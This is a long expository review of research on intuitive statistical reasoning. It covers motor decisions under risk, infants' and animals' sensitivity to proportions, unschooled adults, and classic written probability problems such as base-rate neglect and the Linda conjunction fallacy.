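She should aim slightly away from the red circle when the penalty is smaller and further away when it is larger, even though she will then miss the green circle more often. Someone with a steadier hand could aim closer to the centre of the green circle in both cases.

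Participants moved their aim points as the penalties changed. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, report that participants earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of the amount expected from the best aim points. Participants could exceed 100% by luck.

In that task everyone had the same short time to move. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, let people choose how long to take, but the target lost value with every millisecond. Suppose its value falls steadily from 100 points to zero over one second. A person who hits it half the time at 400 milliseconds, 80% of the time at 500 and 95% of the time at 700 can expect 30, 40 and 28.5 points, so of these three times she should choose 500 milliseconds.

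Dean and colleagues first had 16 people point under four different time limits, to measure how each person's accuracy improved when they had more time. They then calculated each person's best movement time for a target that lost value slowly and for one that lost value quickly. Thirteen of the 16 earned amounts statistically indistinguishable from the best possible. On the whole, people moved slightly too slowly, which cost them an average of 1.9 points, or a tenth of a cent, per trial. Dean and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked the risk of missing, or may have given up a little money to avoid the effort of moving faster.

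### Judging a trend by eye

Scatterplots are a recent invention, and the trend in one is something that students learn to calculate. Textbooks test whether a trend is real with the t statistic. If r is the correlation between the two variables and n is the number of points, then:

t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A given correlation is better evidence of a trend when there are more points. A correlation of 0.3, for example, gives a t of about 1.3 with 18 points and 2.5 with 66.

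In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2021) showed adults noisy scatterplots, some for only a tenth of a second, and asked whether the trend was rising or falling. Participants' answers depended on the slope, the noise and the number of points, and closely followed the t statistic. When they fitted a line to the points, they made it steeper than the standard regression line, which minimises the vertical distances to the points. Their lines were closer to one that minimises the perpendicular distances, which is roughly the long axis of the cloud of points. Ciccione and Dehaene suggest that people may be reusing a visual ability to find the main axis of an object. If so, people's judgments about whether there is a trend largely match the statistical test, but they reach them by a different computation.

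Children can also quickly tell rising from falling linear trends, much as adults do, according to *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* (Ciccione, Lubineau and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's own experiment, children of about five and six continued curves that the researchers had begun. They continued straight lines well, but often straightened curves that should have kept bending. These curves had no scatter, so the drawings are evidence about geometry more than about statistics.

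### What counts as optimal

Trommershäuser and colleagues contrasted their participants' near-optimal pointing with the "grossly sub-optimal performance" of people in economic experiments. Jarvstad and colleagues reply that researchers in the two fields judge people by different standards. In pointing tasks, researchers ask whether a person earns clearly less than an ideal agent with the same scatter in its pointing. In studies of judgment and choice, they typically ask whether the person violates a principle of rational choice, such as having consistent preferences, and they don't allow for noise in the person's thinking.

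The standard for optimal pointing can be lenient. With the 100-point penalty, a person who always chose the third aim point in the table would lose about 3% of her possible earnings, yet the usual test would not distinguish her from an ideal agent. "Indistinguishable from optimal" means only that the data did not show a difference, which is more likely when the data are noisier.

Jarvstad and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people chose between a small, valuable target and a large, less valuable one before reaching for it. Changes in the size, distance and value of the targets affected whether participants counted as optimal, although an ideal agent would have handled them all equally well. Participants also did not make the best use of their time and were less precise than they could have been. The standard analysis does not detect these failures because it takes a person's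 scatter as given, so someone who is inaccurate because they rush can still count as optimal for their level of accuracy.

Another objection is that the ideal is too demanding. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, point out that the usual ideal agent finds the best strategy without spending any time or effort, whereas people need both to plan. They propose a standard that takes this into account. People also don't perform well in every movement task. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* reports that they time their movements poorly when the penalties for being too early and too late differ.

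High earnings are also weak evidence that people know their own scatter. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person who thinks her touches are spread evenly over a disc when they cluster in the middle, and found that she would still earn 97% of the maximum in the reward-and-penalty task. To test this knowledge more directly, they trained 18 people to hit a target quickly, then showed them pairs of shapes, each a rectangle and a circle, and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so an upright rectangle was easier to hit than the same rectangle on its side.

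Hardly anyone's choices reflected this. Eight people chose more or less by area, as if their scatter were far larger than it was. The other ten took some account of their scatter, but eight of them treated it as equal in all directions. Participants made these choices without reaching for the targets, though they knew they would later try to hit a few of their choices for money. The system that aims the hand may have better information than the person can use in a choice, which would be a difference in access to information.

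### Suboptimal choices and simple strategies

Other critics reject the Bayesian account of perception itself. *Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) cites Rahnev and Denison (2018) among those who take the many demonstrations of suboptimal perceptual decisions as evidence against it. Yeon and Rahnev (2020) provided an especially clear demonstration. They briefly showed people an array of circles in four colours and asked which colour was most common, sometimes offering all four as answers and sometimes only two.

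The trials with two options are informative when a person has misjudged the array. Suppose white is the most common colour but she thinks green is, and she has to choose between white and red. She can still tell that white is more common than red if she has kept her evidence about all four colours, but she has to guess if she has kept only "green". Yeon and Rahnev found that a model in which people keep only the winning colour fitted people's choices best, which suggests that very little of a probability distribution is available when they decide.

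Lee and colleagues think people may have kept information about only the most common colour because they needed nothing else. That colour had always been among the options, so a sensible participant could ignore the rest. The researchers added trials that left it out and, over three experiments, made information about the other colours increasingly useful. The best-fitting model changed from one in which people keep only the top colour to one in which they keep the top two, and finally all four.

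This is a good reason not to infer a limit on ability from a simple strategy. However, the evidence for the starting point of the sequence is weak. In the part of the first experiment that followed the original design, the winner-only model was only 1.5 times as likely as the two-colour model and 2.9 times as likely as the full one, and Lee and colleagues consider these ratios too small to choose between the models. The same argument against inferring a limit could apply to written problems, where a reader may also use a short cut that has usually been good enough.

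### Why a fit to Bayes' theorem is not enough

People can act as if they were calculating with probabilities without their brains representing any. It is hard to tell whether their brains do, partly because different internal quantities can produce the same behaviour. In the reaching formula, the weight on the prior depends only on the ratio of the two variances. A person whose prior and sight both have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm will give the same average responses as someone whose prior and sight both have one of 1 cm. A researcher who sees only those averages can fit a Bayesian model to either person, but cannot tell which prior that person holds. Measuring each source of uncertainty separately, as Ernst and Banks did, makes the test much stricter.

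Even a strict test does not reveal the mechanism. Ernst and Banks suggest one that never calculates a variance. It uses a set of visual neurons, each of which responds most to a particular height and less to heights nearby, and a similar set for touch. A clear view produces a sharp peak of activity among the visual neurons, and a noisy view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity, height by height, the result peaks closer to the peak of the sharper pattern, so the weights given to vision and touch change automatically with the quality of the view.

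Whether such neurons represent probabilities depends partly on the meaning of "represent", on which Lee and colleagues say the field disagrees. A strong definition requires a representation to obey the axioms of probability, while a weak one requires only that it carry some sense of uncertainty, as a large sample of possibilities would. Some critics add that responding to uncertainty is not the same as representing it. For example, a driver may slow down in fog because the road looks faint, without estimating how wrong she might be about where it goes.

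Körding and Wolpert's participants treated the clouds differently from the clear dot, even though they never learned how their reaches with the clouds ended. But a crude rule of trusting blurry cues less could also produce this difference. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the multiplying neurons would be a procedure. They would give sight a weight of 0.8 whenever that was the right weight, but the person would not have the number 0.8 available to use in a formula.

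## Infants, animals and adults without schooling

Infants, animals and some adults who have never been to school cannot read a percentage, so whatever they know about chance they know without symbols. If they judge chances well, people don't need lessons or notation to have some statistical competence, though it might be a different competence from the one a student needs in an exam.

### Looking longer at the unlikely

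Eight-month-olds can't say what they expect to happen, so researchers measure how long they look at an event, assuming that infants look longer at what surprises them. Xu and Garcia (2008) used this method to test whether infants can infer what is in a box from a few things that come out of it. Bownds (2008), in *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics*, reproduces their description of one of the six experiments.

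Infants first saw that a large box could hold mostly red ping-pong balls or mostly white ones. The experimenter then brought the box out closed, shook it, shut her eyes and took out five balls one at a time. She drew four red balls and one white on half the trials, and four white and one red on the other half. She then opened the front of the box. Infants looked for an average of 9.9 seconds when the contents did not match the sample and 7.5 seconds when they did.

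If four-fifths of the balls in a large box are red and the rest are white, five random draws will produce four red balls and one white one 41% of the time, but one red and four white only 0.6% of the time. An infant can find the second result odd without knowing either figure. The extra 2.4 seconds of looking show which result she found stranger, but don't measure how improbable she thought it was.

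An infant might also just notice that the colours don't match. Denison and Xu (2010) tested this with 11-month-olds by fixing some of the balls inside the box with Velcro. Schulze and Hertwig report that the infants disregarded the balls that could not come out, so their expectations depended on which balls the experimenter could draw and not only on the overall mix of colours in the box.

Téglás, Girotto and colleagues (2007), in *Intuitions of probabilities shape expectations about the future at 12 months*, tested whether infants can form expectations about an uncertain event without a sample of past outcomes to go by. Twenty 12-month-olds watched films of three identical objects and one different object bouncing around a container with an opening at the bottom. A screen then hid the container and one object came out. Infants looked longer when it was the odd one (12.6 seconds) than when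 it was one of the three identical ones (9.3 seconds).

The odd object might simply have been more interesting, so in a second experiment a bar kept the three identical objects away from the opening. Infants now looked longer when one of those three came out (14.3 seconds against 12.1). Schulze and Hertwig list a 2011 experiment by Téglás and others among those in which infants also considered physical details such as the objects' positions. An object right beside the opening is likely to leave first even if it is the only one of its kind, so an infant who only counted objects would sometimes expect the wrong outcome.

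The method does not always work. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, 19 infants saw a ball come out of a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. Their total looking time did not depend on how likely the draw was, even though one draw was impossible. Only a finer analysis of their eye movements revealed more. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a more recent experiment with a similar procedure, reports that infants also revise their expectations when somebody else is surprised.

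### Lollipops and finger puppets

Infants can also choose between two hidden objects, which requires them to act on what they expect. *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* (Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy, 2020) describes how Denison and Xu (2014) gave infants of about a year such a choice. Each infant first crawled towards either a pink or a black lollipop, which the researchers took to be her favourite. The experimenter then showed the infant two clear jars with different mixtures of the two colours, covered the jars and closed her own eyes. She took one lollipop from each jar, with only the stick showing, and put each in its own opaque cup. The infant then crawled to one of the cups.

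If one jar has both a higher proportion and a larger number of favourites, an infant who only compares amounts will still choose correctly. Denison and Xu therefore used one jar with a higher proportion of favourites and another with a larger number of them. The first held 16 favourites and 4 others, and the second held 24 favourites and 96 others, so the chance of drawing a favourite was 80% from the first and 20% from the second. More infants than expected by chance chose the cup filled from the first jar.

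The infants could have been avoiding the jar with 96 unwanted lollipops. Two further experiments added green lollipops as neutral items, which let researchers change the proportion of favourites without changing the number of unwanted ones. Schulze and Hertwig conclude that infants use proportions. Placì and colleagues are less sure, because some of the 24 favourites may have been hidden behind the other 96 lollipops, and the parents, who were holding the infants and could see the jars, may have given slight cues.

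Placì and colleagues ran their own version, in which parents wore opaque glasses and wide boxes left everything visible. Blue plastic eggs held finger puppets and white ones were empty. One box had 9 blue eggs and 3 white ones, and the other had 16 blue and 48 white. The egg from the box with the higher proportion of blue was chosen by 17 of 34 infants and 18 of 34 three- and four-year-olds, about what guessing would produce.

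The infants' result is hard to interpret. Only 18 of 31 chose correctly even when one box held all blue eggs and the other all white, and in an earlier test nearly half had picked the empty egg over the puppet. The older children's failure is more informative, because 24 of 34 passed the version with a certain outcome. Of those 24, only 14 chose correctly when the boxes were mixed. Girotto and colleagues (2016) had already found that three- and four-year-olds fail such tasks. In one of their studies, where a machine made the draws, three-year-olds were right 90% of the time when the outcome was certain but still guessed when they had to compare proportions.

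### What children do and what they answer

Children probably don't lose an ability between the ages of one and three. Perhaps the infants never had it, or perhaps children use different knowledge when looking than when choosing. Téglás and colleagues found a similar gap within the same children. Three- and five-year-olds watched a ball bounce around a box with one hole on one side and three on the other. A screen then covered the box, and the children pressed a button when they saw the ball come out.

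On the first few trials, three-year-olds reacted in 1.19 seconds when the ball came out on the three-hole side and 1.33 seconds when it came out on the other. But when researchers asked them beforehand where the ball would come out, they showed no preference for the side with more holes. Five-year-olds also reacted faster to the three-hole side, and 31 of 49 chose it when asked.

For half the children, the ball then came out of the single hole on three trials out of four. By the end, the five-year-olds in this group responded faster when it came out on that side. But when asked where the ball had come out most often, 15 of 23 wrongly named the side with three holes. In the group for whom that answer was right, 19 of 24 gave it. The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect of experience on the answers, and children may have said what ought to have happened instead of what did. Still,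 their response times had adjusted to a frequency that most of them reported incorrectly, which is a difference in access.

In the right conditions, five-year-olds can judge which outcome is more likely and revise that judgment when given new evidence. *Basic understanding of posterior probability* (Girotto and Pighin, 2015) describes a box containing four round red chips, one square red chip and three square green chips. When asked which colour the experimenter will draw, five-year-olds say red. If she then says that the chip in her hand feels square, they switch to green.

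Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The prior for red is 5/8, and the likelihood of a square chip is 1/5 if it is red and 1 if green. The posterior for red is therefore (5/8 × 1/5) / (5/8 × 1/5 + 3/8 × 1), or 1/4. A child can skip this calculation by ignoring the round chips and noticing that there are more green squares than red ones.

The same children do badly if the experimenter draws repeatedly from the box and asks for a prediction each time. They tend to alternate between the colours. If she puts each chip back, always predicting red will be right 62.5% of the time, and alternating only half the time. Girotto and Pighin take this as evidence that children reason about possibilities before they can use frequencies. The result may also depend on what the children think the task is, since eight predictions of red in a row would not match the mix of colours in the box.

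### Apes, keas and macaques

In *Apes are intuitive statisticians* (2014), Rakoczy, Clüver and colleagues adapted the lollipop task for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. Nearly all the apes preferred banana pellets to carrots. An experimenter took one item from each of two clear buckets, hid one in each fist and let the ape choose a fist by pointing.

| Better bucket (banana : carrot) | Worse bucket (banana : carrot) | Choices of the better bucket |
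|---|---|---|
| 64 : 16 | 16 : 64 | 71% |
| 16 : 64 | 0 : 80 | 84% |
| 80 : 0 | 64 : 16 | 62% |
| 20 : 0 | 100 : 200 | 80% |
| 64 : 16, experimenter without cues | 16 : 64 | 64% |
| 12 : 3, experimenter without cues | 100 : 400 | 63% |

In the last two experiments, the experimenter could neither see into the buckets nor feel what she was holding, so she could not cue the apes. When the buckets were opaque and the apes could use only smell, they chose correctly half the time. The apes could have learned from eating what they chose, but in the first experiment 20 of 28 chose the better bucket on their first trial.

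The apes cannot have been comparing amounts of banana, because they avoided buckets with 100 banana pellets when the other bucket had 20 or 12. They could have been avoiding carrots, since the better bucket always had fewer carrots. Rakoczy and colleagues reply that an ape who compared carrots should do better when the numbers are further apart. The apes did best when the buckets had 64 and 80 carrots, and no better with 3 and 400 than with 16 and 64. This is a good reply, although in the test with 64 and 80 carrots only one bucket contained any banana, which gave the apes an easier reason to choose it.

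Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, tested six keas, parrots from New Zealand, with good tokens, which earned a reward, and bad tokens, which did not. Three of the six passed within 20 trials when one jar had 100 good tokens and 20 bad ones and the other had the reverse. Four passed when both jars had 20 good tokens but one had 100 bad ones and the other 4. All six passed when both had 63 bad tokens but one had 57 good ones and the other 3. The birds had extra training between these conditions. Five of the six also took account of a barrier that kept the lower tokens out of reach, and three preferred an experimenter who had earlier picked good tokens out of a mostly bad jar.

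A study of ten Tonkean macaques suggests a simpler possible explanation for the evidence that keas use proportions, which Bastos and Taylor call conclusive. In *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?*, Beaud, Detourbet and colleagues (2026) used peanuts, which the monkeys liked, and kidney beans, which they liked less. The group figures also include three more monkeys that completed only some of the trials. Here are the results for the group and for two individuals, Ficelle and Eric.

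| First jar (peanuts : beans) | Second jar (peanuts : beans) | Group chose first jar | Ficelle | Eric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 : 60 | 60 : 240 | 84% | 85% | 100% |
| 128 : 32 | 128 : 512 | 64% | 85% | 75% |
| 128 : 160 | 8 : 160 | 79% | 75% | 95% |
| 56 : 14 | 168 : 672 | 54% | 70% | 10% |
| 32 : 8 | 256 : 1,024 | 43% | 75% | 10% |
| 80 : 80 | 320 : 320 | 37% | 40% | 25% |
| 20 : 20 | 640 : 640 | 30% | 55% | 5% |

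The first jar is the better choice in the first five rows, and in the last two the jars are equally good. Eric did well in the first three rows but nearly always chose wrongly when the worse jar had more peanuts. He seems to have chosen by the number of peanuts and considered the beans only when both jars had the same number of peanuts. The keas' three token tests have the same structure as the first three rows, and so do the two barrier tests if one counts only the tokens above the barrier. A kea that chose the way Eric seems to have chosen would therefore have passed all of these tests.

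Ficelle was the only monkey who consistently chose by proportion. Six, including Eric, relied mainly on the number of peanuts, and two tended to repeat a choice that had just given them a peanut and to switch after a bean. Beaud and colleagues suggest that wild monkeys may seldom meet food sources where amounts and proportions conflict, so going by the number of good items would rarely lead them to a worse choice. *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* reports that a related species failed to draw statistical inferences of this sort. Rhesus macaques did better, but their test measured looking and did not require a choice, so the contrast resembles the one between infants and preschoolers.

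None of these animal experiments directly excludes the possibility that the animals chose the container with the larger surplus of good items over bad ones, because the better container always had the larger surplus too. Rakoczy and colleagues argue that apes who compared surpluses would have done better when the surpluses were further apart, and the apes did not. A more direct test would offer 9 pellets and 1 carrot, a surplus of 8, against 60 pellets and 40 carrots, a surplus of 20.

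### Adults without schooling

Fontanari and colleagues (2014) tested adults without formal education from two Mayan groups in rural Guatemala, the Kaqchikel and the K'iche'. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans could have an innate sense of probability, research shows* (2014), the participants bet on the colour of a chip that an experimenter was about to draw, and bet again after she told them its shape. They also chose between two sets of chips and predicted whether two random chips would have the same colour. This last task requires some thought about combinations, since two red and two blue chips, for example, make six possible pairs, of which four differ in colour.

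The villagers did as well as Mayan schoolchildren and Italian adults. But Alonso-Díaz, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2019) write in *Intrinsic whole number bias in an indigenous population* that, when choosing between two sets, the villagers could have succeeded by picking the one with fewer losing chips.

Alonso-Díaz and colleagues tested the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian rain forest, with pairs of pictures of red winning dots and black losing dots. Seventy-six people who had passed a short non-verbal training chose the better picture 94% of the time when it had fewer winning dots. Twenty-four of them also saw pairs with equal numbers of losing dots, so avoiding losing dots could not help, and they were right 83% of the time. These participants had an average of four years of schooling, so the results are weaker evidence about people with none.

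People who made no mistakes on these pairs still favoured the picture with more winning dots in 72% of cases where the two proportions were equal. American adults do much the same. Most of the macaques also favoured the fuller jar when the chances were equal, although Ficelle did not.

### Whether infants represent probabilities

Leahy and Carey (2020) argue that infants may represent no probabilities at all, and the results could be compatible with this. An infant might picture one object leaving the lottery container and assume that this will happen. If she is equally likely to picture any of the four objects, she will expect one of the three identical ones three times out of four. Infants will then look longer, on average, at the odd one, even though none of them has compared two chances or considered more than one outcome.

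Now let her choose between two jars. She pictures one draw from each, goes for the jar that gave her a favourite, and picks at random if the two draws match. If the chance of a favourite is p for the better jar and q for the worse one:

chance of choosing the better jar = p × (1 − q) + ½ × [p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q) / 2

For Denison and Xu's jars, with chances of 80% and 20%, the formula gives 80%. For the apes it gives 60% with 80 : 0 against 64 : 16, where they scored 62%, and 83% with 20 : 0 against 100 : 200, where they scored 80%. It does worst with 16 : 64 against 0 : 80, where it gives 60% and the apes scored 84%, though there they only had to notice that one bucket had no banana. Even Ficelle's seven scores are all within about 10 percentage points of the formula.

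This fit means that a group average above chance is weak evidence that subjects represent probabilities. It does not establish that anyone pictures single draws, because an animal that compared proportions carelessly could produce similar scores. Researchers could distinguish the two strategies by testing attentive individuals over many trials, since a subject who compares 80% with 20% should be able to choose correctly nearly every time, while one who pictures a single draw from each jar cannot.

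Researchers who think that infants represent probabilities also disagree about how they do it. *理解不确定性*, a Chinese review whose title means "Understanding uncertainty", distinguishes theories based on numerical information, such as proportions, from theories based on logical inference. Cesana-Arlotti, Téglás and Bonatti (2012), in *The probable and the possible at 12 months*, start from logic and ask whether the two accounts conflict or complement each other. An infant watching four objects could consider each way one might leave. Infants can keep track of only three or four objects at once, so she could hardly do the same with 120 lollipops, and success with large jars probably depends on a rough sense of number.

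### From comparing to calculating

Infants, apes and unschooled adults can pass these tests if they know which of two outcomes is more likely. The disease problem requires a figure, 41%, which a person cannot work out from knowing only that a positive result makes illness more likely. The chips are also visible and already divided by colour and shape, whereas the reader of a word problem has to construct the groups from percentages. Girotto and Pighin note that people without number words can compare chances but cannot express them numerically.

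Schulze and Hertwig attribute much of the contrast between capable babies and error-prone adults to how they are tested, since babies experience the events while adults read descriptions of them. If they are right, the early ability may persist but go unused on written problems. These experiments do not test that, because nobody followed the infants to see whether those who looked longer at unlikely draws later did better at probability in school.

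People with a sharper sense of approximate number tend to do better on formal mathematics tests, which Alonso-Díaz and colleagues cite as some evidence of a connection. That correlation could arise because the early sense supports the formal skill, because schooling sharpens the sense, or because attentive people do well on both. Spoken instructions in their own language were not enough for the first 86 Tsimane' participants, whose choices were so mixed that the researchers could not tell whether they were following proportions or amounts. Alonso-Díaz and colleagues also note that students learning written fractions rely too much on the size of the whole numbers, much as adults do with dots, so a bias may carry over into formal work even if the competence does not.

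## Written probability problems

When psychologists began testing adults' statistical judgment in the 1950s and 1960s, they mostly used real objects such as chips, cards and dice, and concluded that people were fairly good statisticians. In the 1970s other researchers used short written problems instead and reached the opposite conclusion.

### Poker chips and cautious updating

Ward Edwards, the American psychologist who founded this line of research, used bookbags full of poker chips. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) describes a typical version. One bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, another holds 30 red and 70 blue, and a coin toss determines which bag the chips come from. The participant sees 12 chips, one at a time, and after each one estimates the probability that they come from the mostly red bag. At the end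 she learns which bag it was, then starts again with a new pair.

Each red chip multiplies the odds on the red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on how many more red chips than blue she has seen:

odds on the red bag = (7/3)^(red chips − blue chips)

After 8 red chips and 4 blue ones, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Edwards found that people moved their estimates in the right direction, and usually in proportion to what Bayes' theorem requires, but not far enough. He called this conservatism. For example, someone who treated those 12 chips as if there were only two more red ones than blue would estimate 84%.

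Researchers offered three explanations: people might underrate the evidence from each chip, combine that evidence badly, or hold roughly the right belief but avoid giving an answer as extreme as 97%. In the last case, the reasoning would be sound and only the reported answer would be wrong. Peterson and Beach's favourable 1967 review covered more than 160 experiments, including many on other skills such as judging averages and correlations.

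Kahneman and Tversky (1972) posed a similar problem in writing in *Subjective Probability*. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards are marked X and the rest O. In deck B, the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws 12 cards from it, 8 marked X and 4 marked O. The task is to estimate how likely it is that the cards came from deck A. Each X doubles the odds of deck A and each O halves them, so again all that matters is how many more Xs than Os were drawn.

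| Cards drawn | Surplus of Xs | Correct probability of deck A | Share of Xs in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 X, 1 O | 4 | 94% | 83% |
| 8 X, 4 O | 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 18 X, 14 O | 4 | 94% | 56% |
| 40 X, 20 O | 20 | over 99.9% | 67% |

A different group answered each problem, and the median answers were close to the values in the last column. Other groups read that five-sixths of the cards in deck A were Xs, which makes each card much stronger evidence, but they gave about the same answers.

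People found 5 Xs and 1 O more convincing than 40 Xs and 20 Os, even though the larger sample is stronger evidence. Caution alone can't explain this, because cautious answers would still rise and fall with the correct ones. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that a person who evaluates evidence "is not Bayesian at all". They proposed that people rely on a heuristic, or rule of thumb, called representativeness, judging how probable a sample is by how much it resembles the population. A sample with 83% Xs looks more like a deck of mostly Xs than one with 67%, whatever the size of either sample.

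The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that when people see the evidence one item at a time, as Edwards's participants did, their estimates depend on the surplus as well as the share. They suspect that people add a fixed amount for each new item. In several experiments of both kinds, people also ignored how much the two bags or decks differed, so the older procedure didn't produce fully Bayesian reasoning either.

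### Small samples

If people judge probability by resemblance, they should ignore sample size. Kahneman and Tversky told Stanford students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Only 10 of 50 students chose the smaller hospital, and 28 said the numbers would be about the same. The smaller hospital should have about 55 such days and the larger one about 25, because the proportion of boys tends to be further from half in small samples.

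*Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that later studies of this problem found success rates from 0% to 85%. People do better when the samples differ more in size or when the result is as extreme as possible, such as a day with only boys. The adults who judged scatterplots at a glance also took account of the number of points. Kahneman and Tversky were therefore probably wrong to write that people's intuitions do not include sensitivity to sample size, but it is easy to write a problem in which people do not show it.

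Trained researchers make similar mistakes. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings, one of them for mathematical psychologists. One question asked them to imagine that they had tested 20 people and found a significant effect, with a z of 2.23, which means the result was 2.23 times as far from zero as chance variation would typically put it. They then had to estimate how likely it was that 10 more people, analyzed alone, would give a significant result on a one-tailed test.

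If the true effect is as large as it first appeared, the expected z with half as many people is 2.23/√2, or 1.58. The test requires at least 1.645, so the chance of success is about 47%. Allowing for uncertainty about the true effect, without favouring any size in advance, raises this to 48%. The psychologists' median answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

Another question concerned a student who gets a strong result with 40 animals and a weaker one, in the same direction, with 20 more. Thirty respondents gave the most popular advice, which was to look for an explanation of the difference between the groups, although a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Tversky and Kahneman point out that these respondents were the opposite of conservative, since they were more certain than the data justified.

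This famous study is not well documented. When Peer Community In, which reviews planned research, recommended a replication by Hong and Feldman (2023), it called the original article's description of its method "shockingly sparse."

### Base rates and whose prior they are

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment about a group of engineers and lawyers. Some participants read that 70% of the group were engineers, and others read that 30% were. When they knew nothing else about a member of the group, they correctly put the probability that he was an engineer at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Then they read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability, who is well liked by his colleagues. The description doesn't help distinguish an engineer from a lawyer, but participants who read it effectively ignored the base rate.

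So these people knew how to use a base rate but stopped using it when they had other information. Base-rate neglect falls considerably when participants watch the random selection or carry it out themselves, according to *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*. Participants may give little thought to a random draw they only read about.

Doctors also do badly on these problems. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes a study in which doctors were told that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that its test has a false positive rate of 5%. They were asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease, assuming they knew nothing about the patient's symptoms. Only 18% gave the correct answer, about 2%, while 45% said 95%.

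People can get such a problem wrong in more than one way. In *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning*, Mandel (2014) discusses a breast-screening problem in which 1% of women have cancer, 80% of those women test positive, and so do 9.6% of the others. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 7.8%. Someone who left out the base rate but otherwise followed Bayes' theorem would answer 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. Most doctors in an early study said 70% to 80%. They may have confused the probability of cancer given a positive test with the probability of a positive test given cancer, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy. In the disease problem with a 15% base rate, both mistakes lead to 80%, so we can't tell from the answer which one a person made. Neither mistake fully explains the errors that practising radiologists made in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret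 the results of CAD technology?*.

Mandel also questions whether people should adopt a stated base rate as their prior. A reader of the disease problem might assume that doctors mostly test people with symptoms and so start from a prior of 50%, which would make 80% the right answer. Mandel finds it ironic that researchers who think people ignore base rates also assume that those people used the base rate as their prior.

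He adds that a single answer does not show how a person revises a belief, because nobody recorded what she believed before. He would call these problems tests of statistical inference rather than of Bayesian reasoning. Edwards's participants, by contrast, reported their beliefs before and after every chip.

Mandel is right about what the problems measure, but people's own priors would justify few of the wrong answers. Even if the test never missed a case, the doctors who said 95% would have needed a prior of about 49% to be right, and they had just read that the disease affects one person in a thousand. If people were using their own priors, their answers should also vary widely. But according to Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Talboy and Schneider found that nearly everyone who got such problems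 wrong used figures straight from the text.

### Linda

People also make mistakes on problems that involve no arithmetic. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied violations of what may be the simplest law of probability, that A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They ranked eight statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Rapaport (2007) reproduces the eight statements in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*.

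Bruckmaier and colleagues report that between 80% and 90% of people judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Representativeness explains it well, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Perhaps readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes a reply based on another version, in which each person ranked only one of the two statements, along with others. The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. This makes the misreading less plausible, because nothing on the page suggested the contrast. However, no individual in that version broke the rule, since nobody ranked both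 statements.

The fallacy is also easier to reduce than its fame suggests. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found significantly fewer violations when participants had a mild incentive to answer correctly. People also tend to recognize that feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers if they imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description and estimate how many belong to each group.

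On Kahneman and Tversky's account, most errors on written probability problems come from intuition, so a low score is weak evidence of how well people would do if they tried to reason formally.

### What changed in the experiments

Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that the verdict on human judgment changed partly because the experiments changed. To support this view, they coded the methods of 604 experiments, beginning with 163 from Peterson and Beach's review and 30 from four articles that Kahneman and Tversky published between 1971 and 1973.

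| Feature of the experiments | Peterson and Beach's review | Kahneman and Tversky's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects | 66% | 3% |
| Concerned people rather than objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |
| Offered incentives | 37% | 33% |

Later researchers mostly followed the newer pattern. In studies of Bayesian reasoning after 1974, the median number of answers was 7, and participants rarely had practice or feedback. Lejarraga and Hertwig found no clear difference in incentives or types of participants that could explain the change of verdict. They also think the two groups of researchers studied much the same abilities, though their coders often disagreed about how to classify the tasks.

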